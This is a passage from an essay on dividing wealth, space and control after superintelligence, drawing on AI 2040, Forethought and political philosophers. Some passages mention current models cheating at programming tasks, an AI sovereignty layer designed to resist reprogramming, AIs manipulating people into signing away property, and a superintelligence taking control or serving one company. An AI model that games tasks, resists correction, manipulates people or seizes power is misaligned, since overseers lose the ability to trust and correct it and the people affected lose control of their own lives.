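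Even then, a thousand times the resources need not be a thousand times as good. With the risk-aversion value of 0.26 that Bostrom uses for years of life, 1,000 galaxies are worth about 166 times as much as one. With a risk-aversion value of 2, a person who already has a galaxy gains almost nothing from 999 more.

The reply also makes arguments that don't depend on astronomical lifespans. Poor people in rich countries rarely starve, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. The reply predicts that poverty after superintelligence will be milder but will still cause suffering and deaths that more resources would have prevented. It also warns that politicians who hear that a permanent underclass is acceptable as long as everyone in it is rich may forget that condition.

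A commenter under the post goes further, arguing that large inequalities grow because the rich can pay for laws that take more from everyone else. This is a stronger objection to sales than the one about lifespans, because a person with one galaxy might have all the energy they could ever use and still be unable to defend that galaxy against a neighbour who owns a million.

Sales could also do harm before anyone leaves Earth. If money will soon buy galaxies, people have a strong reason to get rich before superintelligence arrives, even by cutting corners or fighting safety measures that delay their profits. The reply credits AI 2040's supplement with recognising a similar danger, that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Allowing sales brings that danger back, since money is a form of bargaining power.

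### What happened to Russia's vouchers

The reply compares AI 2040's plan with the Russian vouchers of 1992, which many people sold for quick cash. The two are similar because nearly 150 million Russians were entitled to equal vouchers, but few had any way to judge what a factory was worth, just as few people today could value a galaxy.

They were also choosing during an economic crisis. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, so the voucher's face value soon bought very little, and for months vouchers sold for less than that. The vouchers were due to expire, so people couldn't keep them until the economy recovered. Some people handed their vouchers to investment funds instead of selling them, and some of those funds collapsed or turned out to be frauds.

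The free sale of vouchers was only part of the problem. Under the most popular option, a company's workers and managers could buy a majority of its shares on favourable terms before outsiders could bid, and managers often ended up in control. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped a few businessmen from acquiring some of the most valuable oil and metal companies through a separate scheme in 1995. Banks lent the government money against its shares in those companies, the government didn't repay, and the banks ran auctions that they or their allies usually won.

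The history supports several precautions besides a limit on sales. Claims on space shouldn't expire, the people who run the division shouldn't be able to buy from it, and no government should hold back the best resources to sell privately later. The history is weaker evidence that nearly everyone would sell, because someone receiving a generous dividend would be much less desperate than a Russian pensioner in 1992.

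### What a ban on selling would block

A complete ban on selling claims would stop trades that make both sides better off. Suppose Cara values her claim to a distant galaxy at 10, while a group that wants to build a new civilisation there values it at 100. A sale at 50 would leave Cara 40 better off and the group 50 better off. If she can't sell, both miss out on these gains, and the galaxy may stay empty.

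*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* predicts that nearly everyone will find some use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output home. Shipping the output home works for nearby stars, but most of the cosmic endowment is so far away that delivery would take millions or billions of years.

The reply also points out that the law already stops people from selling some things, including their organs, most American pension rights and themselves. Trammell and Ho mention that Americans can't borrow against their future Social Security payments. These rules protect people from losing something they can't do without, so they are a good precedent for protecting some minimum holding, but a weak one for stopping someone who owns 120 million stars from selling half of them.

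An intermediate rule could let people exchange space for space but not for money or anything else on Earth. Cara could give up her distant galaxy for a small share of a nearby star, and the group could get the galaxy without being rich. This would capture much of the gain from trade while keeping wealth on Earth from determining who gets space. People would try to get around the rule with secret payments, so it would work best alongside a minimum share that nobody could trade away.

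Superintelligence is another reason for such a minimum. In *On owning galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen warns that an advanced AI could surely get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding way. The usual defence of free exchange, that people know their own interests, is much less convincing when the buyer's adviser is far cleverer than the seller. Giving sellers equally capable advisers would help if the sellers could be sure the advisers were on their side.

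### Would property survive superintelligence?

Lermen's main argument is that the whole discussion is mistaken, because property rights depend on somebody powerful enough to enforce them, and a superintelligence would be more powerful than any state. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but the Spanish took it anyway. Lermen thinks it would be strange for a superintelligence to hand over the universe because of entries in a government database. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property to keep the peace, but they would have no need to include humans.

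Lermen adds that an AI that did care about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. This is a stronger argument against dividing resources by present wealth than against equal shares, which such an AI might well consider fair.

In a comment on the post, Alexander defends the survival of property as one possibility among many. If the AI is hostile, nobody gets anything under any plan for dividing space. An AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything, but Alexander thinks this would be very hard to build and that companies aren't trying to. The third possibility is an AI that follows a written specification, as today's systems are meant to, telling it to serve its users and obey the law. Governments and markets would then carry on, with superintelligent advice, and money could keep its value.

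Other commenters doubt that this third possibility is stable. One points out that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their instructions. Another asks what would stop a whole company, rather than a single rogue executive, from building an AI that served the company against everyone else. Alexander replies that a chief executive who tried to seize control would need many people to cooperate secretly, and notes that OpenAI's safety researchers have repeatedly quit and criticised the company in public. That reply is reasonable for a lone executive, but it doesn't address a company whose staff and investors would all gain.

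Alexander listed reasons for doubt in an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. The first superintelligences might erase differences in wealth at once, or after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. *Dos Capital* examines a prediction that investors will end up owning galaxies and identifies its unstated assumptions, including that everybody will respect private property forever and on any scale, and that humans will keep making sensible investments when other minds far surpass theirs.

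Nobody can settle this by argument, but it affects how much a promise of space is worth. If a company offered people a share of the stars instead of shares in the company, it would be offering something it doesn't have in place of something people could use now. A claim on space should only come on top of a dividend or a gift of stock.

Alexander's third possibility is also a reason to act early. An AI that obeys the law would enforce whatever division was in force when it took over enforcement, equal or not. If equal shares are not law by then, a superintelligence will defend the holdings of the people who have the most at that point.

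### Owners who waste or abuse their shares

Equal shares would give vast territory to everyone, including fanatics, sadists and people who want to rule others. If one person in a million used their share to cause suffering, about 8,200 people would do so, and under the lowest estimate each would control 120 million stars. Forethought argues that across billions of galaxies some societies are bound to go badly wrong, even if the chance for any single one is tiny.

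Giving everything to one owner from the same population would leave the expected amount of suffering unchanged. There would be a one-in-a-million chance that the whole universe became a place of suffering, whereas equal shares would make some suffering nearly certain. Most people would probably prefer the risk from equal shares, particularly if a few firm rules applied everywhere. AI 2040's epilogue includes a set of universal rights for this purpose, and the next section covers who could enforce them.

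Waste is a different problem, because an owner can leave a galaxy empty without violating anyone's rights. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would see this as a disaster, while many others would see nothing wrong with it. Owners could sell their resources to people who would use them, but the buyers would be the people with the most money, not necessarily those with the best plans. A rule returning unused claims to a common pool after, say, ten million years would not depend on anyone's wealth.

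### Owning space in common

Some people would not divide space at all. *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026) argues for socialism after artificial superintelligence (ASI), and one commenter gives two reasons for redistributing far more as the world gets richer. The first is that societies tolerate inequality partly to encourage invention, and there will be little left to invent once AI has worked out all the useful technology. The second is that redistribution seems unlikely to happen after superintelligence arrives, so people should arrange it beforehand. The commenter admits that the argument is "quite leaky".

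The argument about incentives is fairly strong for the stars, since nobody has to be paid to make them. It is weaker for probes and power stations, which somebody has to build, at least in the early stages. The argument about timing applies just as well to equal private shares.

Another commenter asks how AI 2040's equal, sellable slices compare with socialism. Under common ownership, people would have a right to income from the stars but no parcel of their own to sell, so the rich couldn't buy them out. *Splitting the sun equally* describes such an arrangement, in which a state-like body pays everyone a basic income from the Sun's output, a much larger version of Alaska's dividend. An equal share of that output would be about 47 quadrillion watts per person, more than 2,000 times the power all of humanity uses today.

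Whoever ran the fund could cut the payments, as in Alaska. But the Sun's output is easier to share as income than a distant galaxy's. A company that collects sunlight near Earth can pay rent every year, but the first payment from Andromeda couldn't arrive until at least five million years after the first probe left. A treaty could keep the solar system in common ownership, pay everyone an equal income from it, and give out individual claims only to resources too far away to provide such an income.

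## Giving each person equal control

Equal shares of space would make people equally rich but not equally powerful. Suppose 100 people each own a hundredth of a planet, and one of them also controls the AI that runs its police and power stations. The other 99 would keep their property only as long as that person allowed it. Companies already separate wealth from control, as Anthropic does with its founders' Class F share.

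Forethought describes how one AI project could gain this kind of power over the whole world. The project's builders must decide whose instructions a superintelligence will follow, and the most obvious choice is the project's board. If superintelligent labour then made up more than 99% of the economy, the board could become something like an unelected world government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2040, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that about ten minds might decide almost everything, because one to five companies could each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. Sharing the companies' profits equally would not change whose values those minds had.

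Equal control still requires some limit on differences in wealth. A commenter under *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that a society can commit to preventing extreme inequality only while its members are still fairly equal.

### Four forms of equal control

A promise of equal control could mean any of these:

- one vote each on common decisions
- a separate domain for each person, meaning a territory or area of life in which that person decides alone
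- an equal chance of deciding for everyone, by lottery
- equal weight in the goals that an AI pursues for everyone

Suppose the 100 people have just arrived on their planet. Sixty want to keep it as wilderness and 40 want to cover it with cities.

| Form | What happens to the planet | What the 40 get |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | All of it stays wild | Nothing |
| Separate domains | Each person decides for 1% of it | 40% of the planet, for certain |
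| Lottery | One randomly chosen person decides for all of it | A 40% chance of the whole planet |
| Equal weight | It depends on how the AI measures preferences | Anything from nothing to the whole planet |

Domains and the lottery give the 40 the same amount on average, but only the lottery can leave them with nothing. That risk shrinks if there are many decisions and each has its own lottery. If the same two groups disagreed about ten questions, the 40 would lose all ten by majority vote. With lotteries they would win four on average, with a 0.6% chance of losing all ten.

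To weigh everyone equally, an AI might give each person a score of 1 if the whole planet is as they want it and 0 if none of it is. It then has to decide how a person's score rises as more of the planet matches what they want, and how to combine everyone's scores.

| How the AI combines the scores | Share of the planet for cities |
|---|---|
| Adds scores that rise in proportion to area | 0% |
| Adds scores that rise with the square root of area | 31% |
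| Multiplies scores that rise in proportion to area | 40% |
| Adds scores that rise in proportion to area, but doubles those of the 40 because they care twice as much | 100% |

The first method gives the same result as a vote, because each extra bit of wilderness pleases 60 people and each extra bit of city pleases only 40. The square root method gives the other 40 some city, because it counts the first part of the planet a person gets for more than the last. The third method comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and here it gives the same result as separate domains.

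The fourth method is the hardest to judge. If the 40 really care twice as much, ignoring that seems unfair. But if the AI relies on what people report, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. A promise that an AI will "weigh everyone's interests equally" is therefore incomplete until the drafter chooses a formula.

AI 2040 leaves this to negotiation. According to *Introducing Plan A*, each country would probably either give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs would then bargain to settle conflicts. People would have equal weight only if their AIs had equal bargaining power, so if the 40 owned most of the world's computers, they might get most of the planet.

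### Which form suits which decision

Voting suits rules that everyone must live under and that later voters can change, such as a limit on pollution. Voting keeps control equal only if nobody can easily create new voters, which digital minds might make possible.

Domains suit choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, such as religion, work or what to build on their own land. They work less well when people want something that loses its value when divided. If the 60 want a wilderness that wolves can cross, 60 scattered plots won't provide it, although owners could swap plots until the wild ones were next to each other.

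A lottery suits a prize that people can't divide and can bear to lose, such as the right to name the capital. It is a terrible way to decide anything that concerns survival. If one of the 100 wanted to kill everyone, a lottery would give that person a 1% chance of doing it, whereas in a vote the other 99 would prevent it.

Equal weighting suits the thousands of small decisions that nobody has time to vote on, such as how to schedule trains or share out electricity. People soon notice mistakes in these decisions and can appeal.

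A drafter can combine several forms of control in the same promise. Each person could decide alone about their own life and land, everyone could vote on common rules, and an AI could handle routine administration within limits the voters set.

### Power over one's own life

The best argument for domains is Bostrom and colleagues' point that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives. In a group of ten, the first option gives each person a domain, and the second is a lottery that makes one person ruler of all ten.

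The lottery is the better choice only for someone who thinks ruling ten lives is more than ten times as good as ruling their own. If the value of power rose with the square root of the number of lives, ruling ten lives would be worth about 3.2 times as much as ruling one, and a 10% chance of ruling ten would be worth only 0.32 times as much. Even this probably overstates the lottery's value, because the loser gives up control of their own life, which matters to them far more than control of a stranger's.

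Bostrom and colleagues call this plausible but cite no survey or experiment to support it. It is easy to believe about most people, but those who compete to run countries and AI companies may be exceptions. People with a cause may be exceptions too. A campaigner who wants as many households as possible to give up meat might value a 10% chance of converting ten households as much as converting one for certain.

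The argument also supports guaranteeing everyone some control more strongly than giving everyone equal control. Once everyone is securely in charge of their own life, it gives little guidance about who should control everything else. Bostrom and colleagues therefore ask for power to be distributed fairly widely, with each person guaranteed at least some power or a set of inalienable rights.

Forethought applies similar reasoning to countries. A state should much prefer a certain 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The United States could therefore gain by promising to share power and benefits with China and to protect China's sovereignty. In return, China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone. China would need a way to check that the United States was keeping its promise and to respond if it wasn't. That would be hard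 to arrange once only the United States had superintelligence.

### Rules that every domain must follow

A domain protects its owner only if somebody stops the neighbours from attacking it. Some acts are also wrong wherever they happen, and some endanger everyone. For example, Ana might torture digital minds on her own land, or Ben might breed a virus that spreads to Cara's.

States already agree on a few universal prohibitions. Bostrom and colleagues point to *jus cogens*, the rules of international law that no state may set aside, which by general consensus include bans on slavery, torture and genocide. They also note that nearly every country has ratified the two main human rights treaties, although China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

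Agreeing on a law's wording is easier than deciding how it applies. For example, it is unclear whether a digital worker designed to enjoy unpaid work counts as a slave, or whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies is murder. UmamiCuboid, who commented on AI 2040 in an online forum, argues that laws against slavery and torture are not well defined and would be nowhere near enough. Whoever had to keep interpreting them would have power over every domain.

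The people who write the first rules will make mistakes, so Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a 19-year limit on every constitution and law. The satellite organisation Intelsat began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Its members replaced those agreements about nine years later.

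Forethought suggests that a law could also expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years. For a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000. But some rules should not lapse by default. If a ban on weapons that could kill everyone ended because voters missed a deadline, there might be nobody left to restore it, so it should stay in force until people agree on a replacement.

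### AI 2040's two layers of government

AI 2040 divides government into a policy layer that humans run and a sovereignty layer that AIs run. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the American president and China's leader would still control day-to-day decisions, while AIs would have the final say over powers that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons. If someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

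The handover happens around 2040, only once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the goals people intended. The reasoning is that the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or a collapse of the agreement between the United States and China, would then come from humans.

The design would help if voters elected a would-be tyrant, which *Liberty by Design*, a proposal for stronger checks and balances, tells planners to assume will happen one day. A president can dismiss a general who refuses an illegal order. An AI that nobody could dismiss would be a stronger safeguard, but only if it also resisted being reprogrammed, since a tyrant would try that first. That resistance would also stop a large majority from correcting the AI if it made a mistake.

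A high threshold for changing the AI is a reasonable compromise. On the planet with 100 people, a change might require 80 votes on two occasions ten years apart. The 60 who want wilderness then couldn't turn the AI against the other 40 without persuading at least half of them, but people could still replace the AI if nearly everyone agreed.

Somebody must also decide where policy ends and sovereignty begins. A leader who postpones an election for two years may call it policy, while opponents call it a coup. If the AI decides which it is, it has much more power than just control of the missiles. A drafter should list the powers that belong to the sovereignty layer and leave everything else to humans.

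In any case, the plan doesn't give people equal control. *Introducing Plan A* describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and about four-fifths of the world's people live in those countries. China's citizens don't elect their leader, either. Even if the AI never misused its veto, everyone would depend on a power they might be unable to remove, which raises the problem of domination covered in the next section.

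### An enforcing AI on every probe

Enforcement gets harder as people spread through space. Forethought points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and by then they might prefer to strengthen their own defences. Punishment would also come too late for some disasters, such as false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all matter inside a bubble growing at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether anyone could cause it.

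In August 2026, Forethought proposed putting a superintelligent enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. The idea develops a passing suggestion in AI 2040's supplement on space. Forethought calls the enforcer a nightwatchman, after Nozick's term for a state that protects people and their property and does nothing else. It would work as follows:

1. The enforcer stays powerful enough to defeat anyone in its colony. To do this, it monitors heavy industry and any new superintelligences that the colonists build.
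2. It stops probes from leaving unless they carry a copy of the enforcer and obey the rules against wasteful racing.
3. It checks how people use computers and other resources, so that it can prevent torture on a vast scale or the building of weapons that could destroy other colonies.
4. It leaves the colonists to govern themselves in everything else.

It could also enforce voluntary contracts between distant people. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth supports a cause that Andy cares about in exchange for Andy's promise to run digital copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. Without an enforcer, Earl might support the cause for two million years before learning that Andy had broken his promise.

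The enforcers would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote by everyone. But a new rule would reach Andromeda about 7.5 million years after somebody on Earth proposed it, because the call for a vote, the returning ballots and the result would each take 2.5 million years to travel. Warnings about newly discovered dangers would also take millions of years to arrive, which supports Forethought's suggestion of delaying expansion until people know most of what technology can do.

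Forethought admits that the proposal would lock in whatever rules the enforcers have. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, but dangerous people will get around them if they are too narrow or too easy to change.

A bug could also affect every colony at once. Using many different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design means a 1% chance that every enforcer has the flaw. With 100 independent designs, that chance falls almost to zero, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one design is flawed. Different designs are safer if the main fear is that the enforcers will turn on the people they guard, while a single design is safer if one rogue colony could destroy all the others.

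The enforcers might need to watch every large industrial site, which some people would see as a loss of freedom or privacy even if the rules were good. Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the universe had expanded so much that galaxies could no longer affect one another. That would end the surveillance but also the protection against torture.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only the narrow common rules. Nobody can give such guarantees today, and Forethought says no current government should have this enforcement power. A drafter could include a ban on probes leaving the solar system until independent experts from many countries had confirmed the guarantees.

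### Domains that fix one creed

Some people would use their domain to keep their descendants from ever abandoning a religion or ideology. UmamiCuboid thinks it would be a mistake to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, even if they obeyed bans on slavery and torture, because so much of those places' potential would be lost.

Others in the discussion defended "live and let live", arguing that it had worked better than religious war. They also doubted that a rigid creed would stay the same for more than a few thousand years. UmamiCuboid replied that leaving a group alone can be disastrous for the people inside it, citing Afghan women after American forces withdrew.

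Historical evidence about how creeds change may not apply once AI can preserve them. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep the whole family faithful, and neighbours might do the same to prove their own devotion. UmamiCuboid credits Wei Dai with raising this kind of lock-in and expects it to be the normal outcome for fundamentalists, whose communities often encourage them never to question their faith. The worry is plausible, but people can belong to a religion without wanting to bind their descendants to it, so the number of domains that would be locked in this way is very uncertain.

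UmamiCuboid would prefer to hand most decisions to a well-aligned superintelligence and promise living people only as much of the universe as was politically necessary. That would prevent many bad domains, but it would also take control from everyone who would have used it well.

A better solution would be to let any adult leave and take an equal part of the domain. The reason for having domains is to give people power over their own lives. If a founder has 999 descendants and decides how all of them live, the founder controls 1,000 lives, but that reason supports the founder's control of only one. Each descendant has the same claim, so anyone who left would take a thousandth of the domain. People outside the domain would lose nothing, and the founder would have a reason to keep the others content.

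A right to leave a community is of little use to someone who has never heard of anywhere else. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Justice Douglas partly dissented because the court had not heard from all the children. Parents could use AI tutors and AI-written books to control what a child learns far more completely than the Amish can.

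*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests one limit, arguing in its comments that forcing descendants to share one's values could violate the universal rights in AI 2040's epilogue. The common rules could require that every child learn about life outside the domain and have a private adviser whose instructions the parents can't change. Many devout parents would see this as an attack on their faith, and some would probably reject the whole agreement over it.

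## Whether a fair outcome can replace a fair process

Suppose ten engineers build a superintelligence in secret and divide everything it produces equally among all living people, themselves included. Cara, the farmer in the earlier examples, first hears of the project on the day her share arrives. She is now as rich as any of the ten. Does she have anything to complain about?

The case for the ten is strongest if there was never any danger, everyone already agreed that equal shares were fair, and the ten gave up all control of the AI when they handed out the shares. Cara could still object that ten strangers had changed her life without telling her, but this objection is minor compared with what she has gained. It would be more serious in a real project, which would almost certainly fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

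In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. The ten have shared all the profits but none of the decisions. Seger and colleagues think the public should have a say in how to balance the first three, and people might even choose to restrict access to some systems.

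### Three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result.

| Kind | Is there a right answer apart from the procedure? | Does the procedure always reach it? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and takes the last slice |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
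| Pure | No | Whatever it produces is fair | A series of fair bets |

The ten made several decisions, and these are not all of the same kind. If equal shares are the right answer, dividing the wealth is like cutting the cake. Anyone can find the correct share by dividing the total by 8.3 billion, so it hardly matters who does it.

Deciding whether to build superintelligence is more like the trial, because the project either was safe enough or wasn't, and no procedure is certain to find out which. A court that convicts a guilty person by tossing a coin reaches the right verdict but denies the defendant the trial they deserved. Similarly, even if the ten judged correctly, they still owed everyone else a fair process.

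Other decisions, such as how much of the galaxy to leave wild, may have no right answer apart from what people choose. Those are cases of pure procedural justice, and Rawls stressed that such a procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out, just as someone is owed winnings only if the bet was actually made.

### Results as a licence for power

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can judge democracy by its results compared with those of other systems, or by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness. Arneson judges it only by results in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019). He sees a political system as a tool, and thinks a society should have whichever feasible system would work best by impartial moral standards. His earlier essay *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, "things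 belong to people who are good for them". If the same is true of power, the ten were entitled to theirs because they used it well.

Arneson imagines five strangers in danger high on a mountain who have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced guides and two are novices. The novices demand an equal vote on the route because the decision affects everyone equally. Arneson sides with the guides. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their participation makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm, even if the worst likely result is a broken bone.

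The example is persuasive, but the ten are in a weaker position than the guides. The climbers got into danger by accident, whereas the ten put everyone in danger themselves. The guides also had track records, and nobody has a record of building superintelligences safely. Finally, Arneson imagines letting the novices unrope and go their own way at slight extra risk, but people can't opt out of a danger that covers the whole planet.

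Even on Arneson's view, a good result would not be enough, because he compares each system with the feasible alternatives. The ten would have to show that an open project with the same equal shares would have done worse.

Wanting good results can also be a reason to insist on a good process. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that people reasonably disagree about what the best future would contain, and argue that choosing institutions that steer towards better outcomes may matter more than picking the outcome in advance. Democracies can correct errors and reach compromises between people with different values, while ten people who trust their own formula have no such way to discover that it is wrong.

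Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers a more exact test of when power is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that people should follow an authority if they would then act better on the reasons they already have than if they relied on their own judgment. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* describes the two main situations in which this happens. The authority may know more, like a doctor, or be better placed to coordinate people, like a traffic officer.

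Raz adds that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. A superintelligence would know better than Cara about almost everything, so this second condition would have to provide nearly all her protection. People should choose their own spouses, for example, even if a computer would choose better. Whether to risk your life on somebody's experiment also looks like a choice people should make for themselves.

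People must also be able to know that an authority meets the test. Placani (2021) gives reasons to doubt that this requirement is feasible even for ordinary authorities, and it would be harder to meet for an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow. Cara could check some of the AI's predictions, but a good record on the weather or medicine wouldn't prove that it would stay honest about who controls it.

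Raz's test concerns whose instructions people should follow. It might show that Cara should obey the ten's rules about trading shares without showing that the ten were entitled to start the project. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* quotes Raz's conclusion that democracy is justified "only if it leads, by and large, to good government", and replies that public authority needs both sound decisions and a fair procedure.

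### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern but denies that this makes them anyone's boss. He argues that power over people needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept, where "qualified" excludes unreasonable views. Cara may agree that experts on AI exist and still reasonably doubt that these ten are the right ones, or that engineering expertise makes them good judges of acceptable risk.

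This is a strong reply to the mountain example, where everyone can see who the guides are. Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough either. Tossing a coin would be perfectly fair to both sides of a dispute but a poor way to make laws. He defends democracy because it can do better than chance and because people with very different views can accept it.

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) argues that people must be able to see that society treats them as equals. Everyone tends to understand their own interests better than other people's, and to favour them without noticing. If ten people decide what counts as equal treatment, everyone else has good reason to suspect that the decision reflects those ten people's interests and blind spots. Because people will go on disagreeing about what equality requires, Christiano thinks giving them an equal say is the only way to treat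 them publicly as equals.

The definition of equality can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of the $158,000 fund, the ten could describe either equal payments or equal incomes as equality, but Cara would get about $45,000 more from equal incomes.

People with no obvious stake also disagree about equal shares. Goldstein and Salib warn that splitting space among everyone would make it expensive to assemble enough of any resource to use it, and would let stubborn owners block useful projects. They think clear, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if whoever arrives first keeps them. Many people would reject that view, but it is reasonable, and the ten never had to answer it.

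### Superiors and kind masters

Niko Kolodny bases the complaint on how people relate to one another. On Arneson's account of his work, social equality is missing when some people have more power or authority than others and aren't firmly disposed to refrain from using it on the ground that this would wrong those others. It is also missing when some people's characteristics generally attract more consideration than other people's. The ten had far more power than Cara and used it, so for a time they stood above her, however kindly they behaved.

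Kolodny's view explains why the same event can be objectionable in one case and not in another. He requires only that nobody have more influence over a decision than anyone else, not that people have any influence at all. If superintelligence had arrived by pure chance and given everyone an equal share, Cara would have had as little say as she had with the ten, but nobody would have been her superior.

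Arneson replies that a dictator might do more for social equality than a democracy does, by using absolute power to keep everybody else on equal terms. He thinks a stable Protestant majority in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland could subordinate Catholics in many ways even though every Catholic could vote. His reply shows that voting doesn't guarantee equality, but not that the ten had to rule alone to achieve it.

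Philip Pettit's objection is about domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do whatever they like, but only because the master allows it. To be free in Pettit's sense, you must be able to choose any of your options without interference, whatever anyone else wants.

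If the ten keep control of the AI that pays out the shares, Cara can spend her share as she pleases, but she has reason not to annoy them. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to technology companies, arguing that "even unexercised power can cause unfreedom" and that people should gain some control over the algorithms that affect them. An equal share of money doesn't give Cara any control over the AI that pays it out.

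Arneson's counterexample to Pettit is a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop people from crossing, but who everyone knows is completely committed to leaving them alone. Pettit's view implies that the troll dominates the travellers, yet they can look it in the eye without fear, which Pettit treats as a mark of freedom. Arneson adds that a benign ruler might be worth having if nothing else could stop ordinary people from bullying one another.

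The example works because Arneson stipulates that the troll will never change. Nobody can be that sure of ten people, who may quarrel, be replaced or lose control of their passwords. Even a 1% chance each year that they turned bad would add up to about 40% over 50 years. So domination by the ten is a serious practical worry, even for someone who thinks a perfectly reliable troll does no harm.

### How the ten came to have so much

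Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that whether a distribution is just depends on its history, meaning whether people acquired things justly and passed them on voluntarily. If a thief steals a painting, sells it and divides the money equally among everyone on the street, including the owner, the equal division doesn't make up for the theft.

This can favour the ten. If they took nothing that belonged to others and endangered nobody, Nozick would say they owed nobody a share. The shares would then be gifts, and Cara would have little reason to complain that nobody had consulted her about them.

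Endangering people is different. Nozick considered letting people cross others' boundaries if they paid full compensation, and noticed that this lets the person crossing the boundary set the terms. In a voluntary deal, the other side can hold out for part of the gain. An equal share might be far more than Cara would have negotiated, but nobody gave her the chance to refuse. The share may compensate her for the risk, as an earlier section argued, but compensating her afterwards doesn't mean anyone had her permission to impose it.

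### Changing the case

None of these philosophers wrote about the ten engineers. The table applies their views to the most benign version of the case, then changes one condition at a time. "Slight" means a complaint only about the time before the ten gave up control.

| Does Cara have a complaint? | Kindest version | The ten might have failed | People disagree about what is fair | The ten can take the shares back |
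|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson: results | No | Yes, if the risk was too high | Only if the ten chose badly | Yes, if they might do it |
| Estlund: acceptable reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano: public equality | Slight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kolodny: superiors | Slight | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| Pettit: domination | Slight | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| Nozick: history | No | Yes | No | Yes |

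Putting Cara in danger gives her a complaint on every view, though on Arneson's only if the risk was too high. The equal share doesn't remove this complaint, because she receives it only if the project succeeds. People who praise the outcome are therefore considering only the cases that went well. If ten such projects each carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them did, and then nobody would be alive to receive a share.

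The ten's power to take the shares back is almost as damaging. Making the division permanent would end their domination, but nobody could then correct the mistakes in their formula. It would be safest to let the recipients change the division together, prevent the ten from changing it alone, and protect any minority from a majority that wants to rob it.

Suppose a worldwide vote would have chosen the same division as the ten did. That is good evidence that the division was reasonable, but it doesn't give the ten the authority of a vote. If a president who is certain to win re-election cancels the election, it is still a coup, even though the same person stays in office. The ten would have gone ahead whatever people wanted, so they matched public opinion only by luck.

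The question put to this hypothetical vote also matters. Perhaps 80% of people would choose equal shares if superintelligence were coming anyway, but only 40% would vote to build it. The ten could then truthfully say that most people support the division, even though most would oppose the project. Nozick would go further and deny that even a real majority can accept a risk of death on behalf of those who voted no.

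### Consent that nobody gave

The ten might say that Cara would have agreed if they had asked her. Doctors use similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient, which is justified because the patient can't answer, waiting could be fatal, and almost anyone would want the operation. Cara could have answered, but the ten chose not to ask her.

Dworkin objected to Rawls's veil of ignorance, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The thought experiment can still help to show that a division is fair, but it can't replace permission.

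Estlund defends one exception, that refusing consent has no effect when refusing is wrong. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. A passenger who refuses for no good reason still has to obey. The ten could argue that Cara would have been wrong to block a technology that might cure ageing for billions of people.

This argument depends on the size of the risk. Under Jones's model, discussed in an earlier section, the average American should refuse a 10% risk of extinction even for unlimited wealth, while someone earning half as much should accept it. If sensible people would disagree about taking such a risk, refusing it isn't plainly wrong, and the ten can't assume that everyone would have agreed.

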